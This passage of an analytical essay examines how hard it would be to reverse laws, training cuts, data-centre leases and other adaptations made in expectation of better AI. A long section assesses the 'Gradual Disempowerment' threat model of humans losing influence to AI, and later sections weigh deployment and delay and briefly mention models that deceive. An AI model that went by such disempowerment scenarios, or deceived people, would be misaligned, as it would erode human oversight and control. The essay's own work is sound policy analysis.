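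Colorado went further and, on 14 May 2026, repealed and replaced a 2024 law meant to protect consumers from discrimination by AI systems, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The original law never took effect. Its replacement is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a move from regulating the technology to regulating its effects on people. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have since complained about the tight timetable for the new rules.

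Other states are still adding rules. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large AI developers to disclose risks and submit to independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

These cases show that legislators can change AI rules fairly easily before the rules apply, when few companies have paid to comply and no agency has built its work around them. They are weak evidence about repealing a law after ten years in force. By then, its defenders might include auditors, enforcement staff, and established companies that had paid to comply and would be happy for new competitors to face the same expense. Some defenders would also have a good argument, since software that screens job applicants, for example, can discriminate whether or not AI improves further. A stall would weaken the argument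 only for rules aimed at more capable systems.

Suppose a rule of that second sort covers 200 companies. Each spends €500,000 to set up its compliance system and €100,000 a year to run it, and after a stall the rule prevents only €15 million of harm a year. Repeal would save €20 million a year in running costs, a net gain of €5 million a year, but would not recover the €100 million spent on setup. If the companies dismantled their systems and AI then began to improve again, they would have to spend that €100 million a second time. Ignoring interest, repeal pays only if nobody needs the rule for at least 20 years. Suspending the rule might be better if companies could keep their systems in working order cheaply.

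Deregulation in anticipation of better AI can be just as hard to undo. Suppose a government stops requiring a qualified adviser to approve pension advice because it expects AI to give better advice than people. Companies set up cheap services without advisers, but AI then stops improving while it still makes serious mistakes. The companies would defend the exemption because their prices depend on it. Their customers would struggle to oppose them, since many would not discover a mistake until they retired. If the government restored the rule, the companies would have to find advisers, some of whom would have left the profession.

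Whether an unneeded rule does more harm than a missing one depends on the rule. An unneeded audit mostly wastes money, while a missing check on pensions can leave someone poor in old age. But an unneeded rule could also keep a useful medical tool from patients. How long a policy lasts does not show whether it was a good idea.

### Closed courses and new curricula

Schools and universities can adapt to expected AI by dropping subjects or by adding them, and these changes differ greatly in how hard they are to undo. In 2025 Beijing began requiring schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. If AI stopped improving, teachers and publishers might want to keep the lessons, but the city could return the hours to other subjects without much trouble. It might have no reason to, since pupils would still need to understand the AI that already existed.

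Foreign-language study in England shows how a subject can shrink and only partly recover. In 2004 the government stopped requiring pupils to study a language after the age of 14. The share taking a language exam at 16 fell from 76% in 2002, the year the government announced its plans, to 40% in 2011. By then the government had begun to judge schools partly on how many pupils took a set of subjects that included a language. The share rose to about half by 2014, then stopped rising.

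This was not a response to AI, and it is an imperfect test of reversal because the government never restored the requirement. But part of the difficulty is likely to apply to any subject that schools drop. When fewer pupils study languages at 16, there are fewer language graduates several years later, and so fewer potential teachers. Schools that want to expand the subject then have trouble finding staff.

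A university that closed its translation degree because of a forecast about AI would face a similar problem. Its lecturers would have left, and another department would have taken over their rooms and budget and would resist giving them back. Even with the money to reopen, the university would need to persuade applicants that the degree had a future. It could make reopening easier by suspending admissions for a few years while a smaller staff taught other students, much as the quarry trains kept the track to Okehampton in place. However, it would be paying for expertise it might never need.

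### Data centres and power lines

Data centres are the largest physical commitments made in expectation of future AI. In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments by five American technology companies, including some leases of up to 30 years. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and some would make sense even if AI did not improve beyond existing systems.

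Suppose a company has 25 years left on a lease at $100 million a year when AI stalls. Its data centre now earns $70 million a year after running costs but before rent, so the company loses $30 million a year. The landlord could re-let the building for $60 million a year, so it would want $40 million a year in compensation to cancel the lease. At a discount rate of 5%, staying costs the company about $420 million in present value and leaving costs about $560 million, so it stays. The company makes no further error by staying, because the building is worth more to it than to anyone else. But the lease keeps the computing capacity in place long after the forecast behind it has failed.

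If AI stalled, spare data-centre capacity would probably make existing AI cheaper, which could encourage more employers to use it. After the telecoms crash of 2001, much of the fibre-optic cable that companies had laid for expected internet traffic was unused, and later buyers got it at low prices. The effect on AI might not last, because chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings and power lines, and a company might decline to replace them even if it kept its building for 30 years.

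Landlords, lenders and construction workers would defend these projects, as would towns that rely on the tax revenue. If an electricity company builds power lines for data centres that never open, its other customers may have to pay for them. To prevent this, Ohio's regulator decided in 2025 that large new data centres served by one of the state's main electricity companies must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rule gives developers a reason to forecast their demand more carefully, though it does not make the power lines any easier to remove.

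### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it, so a law that nobody pays attention to lapses instead of staying in force. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them, sunset clauses should be effective against rules that have outlived their purpose. But if Pierson is right about the groups that benefit from a policy, those groups will be ready to lobby for renewal when the date arrives.

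Laws with expiry dates sometimes lapse and sometimes become permanent. An American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, because Congress did not renew it. Sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. Neither case shows that legislators weighed the evidence well. The weapons ban lapsed although many people thought it was still needed.

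States have also applied sunset clauses to whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and tended to close small agencies rather than large ones. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Agencies sometimes improved their procedures when they had to justify themselves, so counting closures understates what the reviews achieved. This evidence comes mostly from individual cases and does not show how often a sunset clause ends a law that ought to end.

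A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause. The AI Act, as the EU first adopted it, requires the European Commission to evaluate the law every few years, but the law stays in force if nobody acts on the findings. This prevents useful safeguards from lapsing by accident, but it can also leave obsolete rules in place.

A law's expiry date matters too. If an audit law might lapse in two years, few people will train as auditors, and companies may put off compliance, hoping the law disappears. A law that lasts 15 years gives everyone time to adapt to it and prepare to defend it. No length is obviously best, but it should be long enough to learn something about AI's progress and short enough that the alternatives still exist.

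Governments can apply the same device to deregulation. In the pension example, the exemption from human approval could expire after five years unless legislators had evidence that AI advice was good enough. Companies would know from the start that they might need advisers again, and some would keep a few on staff.

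## Gradual disempowerment if AI stops improving

A pension company that employs human advisers has to keep them reasonably content, because they can resign, strike or refuse to recommend a bad product. If software gives the advice instead, the company no longer needs their cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It hypothesizes that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, even if no AI system ever rebels or seizes power. The paper argues that this loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

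"Gradual Disempowerment" is about AI that keeps improving until it does nearly everything better than people. If AI stopped improving, only some of the paper's premises would still hold.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but they also can't function without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of America's GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so companies need people as both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited how much damage they could do. This premise describes the world before advanced AI, so it doesn't depend on further AI progress.

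In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replies that nobody was in overall charge, but that systems which failed people badly enough eventually broke down because they depended on people's cooperation. The premise requires only that systems depended on people in this way.

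The next premise is that AI reduces the need for people. Competition drives this, since a company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Of all the premises, this one depends most on continued progress. Existing AI could keep replacing people for years after a stall, but it could not take over work it does badly. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and calls the case for expecting such AI speculative.

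However, people might lose some influence before AI can replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. A newspaper whose journalists let an assistant choose the angle of each story might outsell its rivals while employing just as many journalists. If the assistant chose differently than the journalists would have, the news would reflect human judgement less. Existing AI could have this effect, so a stall would not prevent it.

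Kulveit and colleagues then argue that people's influence weakens as the need for them falls. Their example is rentier states, which depend less on taxing their citizens because they have other income, such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared some of the oil wealth while giving citizens little say in how they are ruled. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens can keep their influence even when their government has other sources of income. Kulveit and colleagues' premise could still apply if AI stopped improving, but it implies that people's influence falls only as far as the need for them does.

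The loss could also spread from one part of society to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people regain an income but rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. None of this requires better AI, although a stall would limit the profits available for lobbying.

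The final premise is that the loss becomes effectively irreversible because people no longer have the means to correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A stall might come too late to prevent the loss of influence, but people would still have a way to restore it as long as employers and governments needed work that AI could not do.

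People can also be needed for their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation until it passes a threshold, after which income from capital and AI is enough to maintain and expand it without them. If AI stalled before the threshold, investors would still need workers' savings. But the required investment in the model includes the cost of advancing the technology, so an economy that stopped trying to advance it might need less from workers than before.

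### Anticipatory disinvestment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes a mechanism called anticipatory disinvestment, which works through expectations alone. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train anyone to do it and individuals have less reason to learn it, so both put their money and effort into AI instead. As skilled people become scarce, replacing them with AI becomes more attractive and eventually necessary, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling.

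If AI stopped improving, the last step would fail. AI would still be unable to do the work, even if few people had learned how, so there would be a shortage of skilled people instead of a completed transition.

Kulveit and colleagues cite no data for this mechanism, and other evidence is mixed. The German tax advisers in Brüll and colleagues' experiment planned extra training, some of it in AI and legal technology, which is evidence against the mechanism. But these plans covered existing staff, and a firm can train its current clerks while hiring fewer beginners. Firms that already used AI regularly responded to the information by planning fewer dismissals but also less hiring.

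The recent fall in computing enrolment may be a clearer sign of disinvestment. MarketWatch (2026) reports that undergraduate computer science enrolment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% to 555 in one year. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below. But ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that employers have also slowed their hiring of entry-level developers, so students may be reacting to the current shortage of jobs rather than to a forecast.

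Firms can also preserve skills they expect to need less often. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm loses output whenever it gives a worker a task that AI does better, but the worker's practice maintains a skill the firm will need if the AI fails. Suppose a clerk produces £80 of work a day and the AI would produce £100. Having her do the work one day a week costs the firm £20 a week, which could be cheap insurance against the AI failing. As with training juniors, however, a firm has less reason to pay for this if it expects her to leave.

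### Would people regain their leverage?

Suppose a government expects AI to run its tax office within five years. It stops recruiting inspectors, closes their training college, and persuades their union to give up the right to strike in return for generous redundancy pay. AI then stops improving when it can process simple returns but cannot investigate a multinational company. The government still needs inspectors, but many of the experienced ones now work for the companies they used to investigate. New recruits have few people to learn from and cannot strike. Inspectors lost jobs, skills and bargaining power because of a forecast, and would not automatically regain them when the forecast proved wrong.

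Loss of expertise is the most convincing way gradual disempowerment could continue after AI stops improving, because it requires no further progress. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that immediate savings can hide this loss until a society no longer knows how to maintain systems it still depends on.

The best reply uses Kulveit and colleagues' own reasoning that being needed gives people influence. If AI cannot do the work, people should regain that influence. A government that cannot investigate multinationals without human inspectors has to offer whatever will attract inspectors. The fewer people who have the skill, the more each of them can demand, including the right to strike. Mowshowitz also counts the ability to stop working as a source of ordinary people's leverage, although he expects AI to remove it eventually.

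The reply works well for lost skills, since people who still have a skill gain influence when it becomes scarce. It works less well for lost rights, because being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour, but this gave the workers very little influence because they could not leave.

Organisation matters for the same reason. An office's 1,000 staff might produce £100 million of work a year with AI's help, while AI alone would produce £30 million. If they all stopped working, the employer would lose output at a rate of £70 million a year, so it would have to take their demands seriously. If the union has disbanded and only one person resigns, the employer still needs its staff just as much, but it loses at most about £70,000 a year, and less once it finds a replacement. Workers can often form a new union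 once they realise they are needed, but that is much harder if the law changed while everyone believed the forecast, because laws tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone.

### Two levels of stall

If AI stalls when it can do only junior work, the office in the example still needs its senior staff. If it stopped training beginners because of the forecast, senior people will become scarcer and gain leverage over the employer. Young people have less leverage, because the employer can manage without them for years. Most taxes still come from people's work, and the state still relies on human police, soldiers and officials. People as a whole have not lost much influence, but some of it has moved from the young to people with established careers.

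The greater danger at this level is that society gets worse at tasks it still needs people to do. In Ide's model, where beginners learn from experts, a one-off improvement in automation lowers overall welfare if society gives enough weight to later generations. But a loss of skill, such as a shortage of good accountants, is not disempowerment, because people would still decide what to do about it. They would also have a strong reason to train more accountants.

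Office workers would have much less leverage if AI stalled when it already did most office work. If AI alone could now produce £90 million of the office's £100 million, a complete strike would cost the employer only £10 million a year, and it might well accept that loss instead of giving in. The forecast that people would not be needed would have been nearly right, so most of them would have little to bargain with. The reply then applies mainly to the few office workers whose tasks AI still cannot do, and to nurses, builders, soldiers and others who work mostly outside offices. They could use their leverage to help former clerks, but they might prefer lower taxes.

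The state would also depend less on office workers' taxes, though the adjustment could strain public budgets. In the main calibration of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises economic output by 12% but shifts income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Automating more public services then adds to the pressure on budgets in the European Union as a whole and in all but two of its member states. The model assumes everyone still has a job, so it probably understates the problem.

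Governments could respond by taxing capital or AI more heavily. *Position* urges them to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But such a tax would make a government less dependent on its workers, and *Position* blames the same condition for the neglect of citizens in oil states. How serious this problem is depends on how much of people's influence comes from taxation. Mowshowitz, who otherwise endorses the gradual disempowerment argument, doubts that taxation is crucial.

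The best AI agent completes 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a stall today would probably fall between these two levels. Employers would have to bargain again with many, but not all, of their staff. The later AI stalls, the less leverage people would regain when a forecast fails.

### Dependence and slow adoption

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI, rather than further progress in it, makes society's adaptation hard to reverse. Companies use AI to keep up with competitors that use it, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. By then, people have also lost the skills to do the work themselves. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement" and compares it to an electricity grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm.

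If AI stopped improving, this obstacle would remain and could grow, because companies would have years to build existing systems into more of their work. Countries would also be reluctant to give up their military AI while their rivals kept theirs.

But people may still be able to control a technology that they can't switch off. No modern country could do without electricity, yet governments regulate prices, close old power stations and decide where to build new ones. AI is harder to control than a grid if it also makes the decisions, particularly if officials no longer understand them. A stall would help, because engineers and regulators could spend years studying systems that were no longer changing. Entanglement is therefore a good reason to doubt that society could return to life without AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could regain influence over how it is used.

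Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades and control to remain mainly with people and organisations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of these effects more than AI's capabilities do. They see institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows that a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, could invalidate the framework.

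If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, employers would still need most of their staff when AI stalled, and people would have kept most of their leverage. But anticipatory disinvestment can happen even when adoption is slow. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, while a student can abandon radiology as soon as she reads a frightening forecast. Her decision can do lasting harm even if they are right that the forecast was wrong. Slow organisational change protects people from sudden automation, but it could also delay efforts to rebuild training programmes.

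### Resistance and reinterpretation

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence tends to cause further losses. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out how people reinterpret what is happening to them, organise against it and change the rules. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI. Countries with different institutions are also likely to respond differently, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible.

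In a simple model, the effect of a stall depends on whether lost influence leads to further losses or to resistance. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and the spread of AI removes 3 points a year. If they also lose 1 more point each year for every 10 already lost, they run out during the sixteenth year. A stall after five years, when they have lost about 18 points, ends the 3-point annual loss but not the further losses, and they lose the rest over roughly another 18 years. If resistance instead restores a tenth of the lost influence each year, the total loss never exceeds 30 points, even without a stall. After a stall at five years, it falls from about 12 points to 6 in under seven years.

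Nobody can measure influence in points like these, but the example shows the main disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions, and they think intervention is still possible. But they expect competition to weaken such efforts, and advanced surveillance to help governments suppress protest. Jedlička is right that they treat resistance mostly as something people should attempt rather than as part of their scenario, but he does not show that it would succeed. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and he acknowledges that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

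A stall should make resistance easier, because companies that keep people in charge would no longer fall further behind with every new model. But it could also lead people to stop worrying about AI, and campaigns to restore lost rights might then struggle for attention just when they had the best chance of success.

Jedlička also argues that expectations of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI exists, or even if it never does. When enough people believe that a technological threshold is near, their reactions can change how AI develops or who may use it. He calls this a "social singularity". It resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. People frightened by a prediction about AI could also prevent it from coming true.

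A forecast can therefore increase people's influence as well as reduce it. Suppose that nurses, alarmed by predictions about AI, win a legal right to approve any automation of their work. If AI then stalls, they may keep that right for decades, for the same reason that other laws outlast their causes. But groups that are already well organised are the most likely to win such protection, so people who had little influence to begin with are less likely to benefit.

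Jedlička concedes that society could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Neither a quiet decade nor a few strikes would therefore show whether resistance was working.

### Losing power without losing income

Some critics question whether losing relative power would be bad at all. Replying to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that Europe's aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution but did not necessarily become worse off as individuals, while most other people benefited. He argued that humans and increasingly powerful AI systems could likewise both gain from trade, and that AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration. In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he called the term "disempowerment" too vague, since people might receive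 less than 1% of the world's income and still live very well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers that complaint by separating relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues still consider the relative kind a great loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards goals it chose. They also use the aristocracy to make the opposite point, drawing on an essay by Beren Millidge. Landowners started with most of the wealth and still lost power, so owning capital may not protect people. Both uses of the example can be right, because the aristocrats' comfort depended on others continuing to respect their property.

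A stall weakens Barnett's case in one respect. If AI never became capable enough to pursue goals of its own, the influence that office workers lost would go to other people, such as the owners of AI companies and the officials who direct the systems. No new kind of being would make gains that might outweigh the workers' loss. Judging whether the change was acceptable would then raise the familiar question of how much power a few people should have over everyone else.

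The difference between power and income also limits what the evidence on displaced workers can show about gradual disempowerment. A claims handler who earns 15% less ten years after a layoff can still vote, and if insurers are short of staff she may have more bargaining power than before. Conversely, if a government benefit replaced all of her earnings, she would lose no income but could no longer threaten to stop working. Falling wages are a reason to suspect that workers have become less necessary, but they do not measure how far employers or governments respond to what people want.

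Kulveit and colleagues suggest some more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation, which affects whether citizens can understand it. These would help show how widely people had handed over decisions, but not whether they could take them back. For example, a company might let AI set its prices every day and still overrule it whenever customers complained.

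A better test would compare two regions where people had recovered the same income after a stall, one where most had returned to work and one where most lived on payments funded by taxes on AI. Researchers could measure how often each region's government changed course when most voters wanted it to, and compare this with the years before the forecast. If both governments remained as responsive as before, being needed for work would matter less than Kulveit and colleagues think. If government became less responsive only where people lived on payments, that would support their account, provided the regions had been similar beforehand. If it stayed less responsive even where people had returned to work, then recovering their jobs and income would not have restored their influence.

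## Reversibility arguments in AI strategy

If a society might not recover the jobs, skills and rights it gives up because of a forecast, it should be careful about steps that are hard to reverse. But people use reversibility to argue for opposite strategies. Some want companies to release AI and correct mistakes as they appear, while others want to slow development because people can end a delay but cannot undo every disaster. Some want governments to regulate early, before habits become hard to change, while others oppose laws based on forecasts because laws stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Much of the disagreement is about how hard a decision would be to undo, and whether people can learn what they need to know before making it.

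### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth giving up an immediate gain to keep a choice open until more is known. They were partly concerned with building on wild land, which is hard to restore. The value of keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value.

Suppose a government can adopt an AI system now or wait a year. Adopting now brings a gain of 10 in the first year. After that, the system turns out to be worth either 100 or −120, with equal probability. If the government can never undo its decision, adopting now is worth

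10 + ½(100) − ½(120) = 0.

If the government waits and learns the truth during the year, it adopts only in the good case, so waiting is worth half of 100, or 50. A government that overlooked the chance to learn would expect to lose 10 by adopting a year later, so it would plan not to adopt then. It would value waiting at 0, the same as adopting now. The quasi-option value is the 50 it overlooked.

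If the government can undo adoption at a cost of c, it loses c instead of 120 in the bad case, so adopting now is worth 60 − c/2. That beats waiting only if c is below 20.

The answer changes if people can learn the truth only by using the system. Waiting is then worth 0, while adopting is worth 45 even if c is 30, and more than 0 at any c below 120. More generally, let q be the probability that a year of waiting reveals the truth. Waiting is worth 50q, so adopting now is better if c is below 120 − 100q. If q is one half, the limit is 70. Anyone who wants to delay a technology because it is irreversible therefore also has to show that we would learn something by waiting.

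### Deploying and correcting mistakes

The premises of the argument for early deployment are that many of AI's harms appear only in real use and that people can easily undo a deployment once they see the harm. If both are true, early deployment reveals problems sooner and risks little. In the example, q and c are both low.

The economist Joshua Gans makes the best case for this view in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), using a two-period model. The more widely a society adopts AI in the first period, the more likely it is to detect any harm before the second. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period but does damage of 30 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If adoption revealed nothing about harm, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below a third. If adoption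 is reversible and reveals whether AI is harmful, it is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%. At 45%, society expects to lose 3.5 in the first period, but the chance to continue in the second if AI proves harmless is worth 4.95.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. This is plausible, since researchers can test in a laboratory whether a tutoring program gives correct answers, but not whether pupils across a country will stop doing their own homework.

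In Gans's model, faster adoption is no longer always better when adoption is irreversible. A planner who is optimistic about AI adopts it more slowly, to avoid getting stuck with a mistake, while a moderately pessimistic one may still adopt a little to learn. If laboratories can detect the harm, learning is never a reason to speed up. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and conclude that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate.

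Lasting anticipatory adaptation can make c, the cost of reversal, much higher than it looks. Suppose a hospital adopts an AI system that reads scans, and switching it off would cost 5. The deployment has also convinced nearby medical schools that the next version will make radiologists unnecessary, so they have closed training places. Restoring those places would cost another 40. Adopting the system is then worth 37.5 instead of 57.5, which is less than the 50 from waiting. Adopting is still better if nobody could have learned the truth by waiting. Early deployment can therefore be right even when the cost of undoing it is high, but being able to switch the system off does not show that this cost is low.

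The company that sells the system may bear only the cost of 5, and so may deploy it when society would do better to wait. Gans adds that by the time a harm appears, one design may be so far ahead that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. Gans recommends funding a variety of designs early.

### Slowing down

The case for slowing down assumes that people can end a delay whenever they choose, but could never undo human extinction or a permanent loss of influence to AI. On this view, people should delay if extra time makes such outcomes less likely. In the example, this means c is at least 120 and q is high.

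The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues cautiously for restraining AI development. He is more confident that the world should be able to restrain it, which he calls "building the brakes", than about when it should do so. Even a perfectly managed delay has drawbacks, because safe and very advanced AI might reduce deaths and protect civilisation from dangers such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts an average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

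Suppose the first year of delay lowers that risk by 2 percentage points, and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. By Carlsmith's figures, people alive today would gain from extending the delay to about two years, and civilisation as a whole would gain from extending it to about five. He thinks several years of delay could easily pass the test but decades might not. He criticises advocates who would demand something like proof of safety before development resumed.

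Even a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk would far outweigh a shortage of accountants. If the danger is as great as Carlsmith fears, anticipatory adaptation barely weakens the case for delay. Such adaptation matters much more when the delay is meant to avoid a smaller harm, such as bad medical advice.

Matthew Barnett, who also questioned whether losing relative power would be bad, objects that large changes tend to be harder to undo than small ones. The argument would therefore justify delaying all large changes, including the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. This is a strong objection to anyone who relies on irreversibility alone. The best reply is that waiting has quasi-option value only if we learn something from it. People in 1760 could have learned very little about factory towns or climate change by postponing industry, so q was close to zero.

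The reply works for AI only if a delay would be more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks this is true now but was not in 2023, when prominent figures called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei has a commercial interest in believing that his company was right to keep building. But in *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also judge the 2023 proposal premature in hindsight. If they are right, developers had to build fairly capable AI before anyone could learn much by waiting.

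People also might not be able to choose when a delay ends, because someone else might end it first. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer paused while a secret project kept improving at that rate, the project could catch up in a little over two years with a tenth of the leader's computing power, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. An international body strong enough to prevent this might be hard to dismantle. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power dangerously, and he suggests sunset clauses as one safeguard.

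A country's willingness to wait also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to rush, it has a reason to rush too, but if it expects restraint, it may well prefer to hold back. Each country's expectations about the other can therefore be self-fulfilling.

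Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit instead of a complete pause. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, but can never shrink it. The regulator knows less than the firm and cannot be sure how the firm learns. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. It also has no reason to abandon this policy later, so firms can rely on it. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), compares a similar moving cap to the boundary of a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out new products under supervision.

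In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation to slow the process by which AI improves AI. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

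Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to develop and the wait adds its full length to that time. Ten generations would take five years with no wait, about five years and five months with a 14-day wait, and seven and a half years with a 90-day wait. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with older models during each wait.

### Regulating early or late

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Supporters of early regulation conclude that governments should act while change is easy, even if the evidence is incomplete. They assume that c starts low and rises quickly. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy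 to correct.

Suppose the cost of undoing adoption, c, is 5 on the day an AI system is launched and rises by 15 with each year of use. If waiting would have revealed whether the system is harmful, adopting immediately is better only if any harm is discovered within a year, while c is still below 20. But c can start rising before the launch if people adapt in anticipation. If schools and employers have already spent two years preparing for the system, and preparation hardens habits as fast as use does, c is 35 on the first day. A government that waited for the launch before considering regulation would have missed the period when c was below 20, but acting two years earlier would have meant regulating a system that nobody had yet seen.

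Those who oppose legislating based on forecasts apply the same reasoning to laws. Legislators often misjudge where a technology is heading, and laws tend to stay in force long after the vote. A government that holds back can still legislate later, so they argue that it should wait for evidence. They assume that an unneeded rule is hard to undo and that a missing one is easy to add.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now but start preparing immediately, spending almost without limit. It warns against overregulation partly because regulation is harder to change than people expect. One of its examples is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Preparation should start now because governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible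 legal powers. Winter and Bullock think AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, so they consider the spending worthwhile even if there is a 95% chance it will be wasted.

Their proposal is sensible if an unnecessary agency does less harm than an unnecessary strict rule. It probably does, since staff hired to test new models could test existing ones if progress stalled. Winter and Bullock accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off. But they count the cost of preparation in taxpayers' money and leave out the difficulty of closing a redundant agency. That difficulty makes almost unlimited spending harder to defend.

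Waiting to legislate also affects behaviour. A rule becomes harder to add once companies depend on its absence, as with pension advice without human advisers. If companies expect a rule, they may react before it exists. Gans cites research that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a legal change that might have made manufacturers liable for more harms. Some of the lost implants might have helped patients, and a later announcement that the law would stay as it was would not have brought them back immediately.

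### Adaptation during a pause

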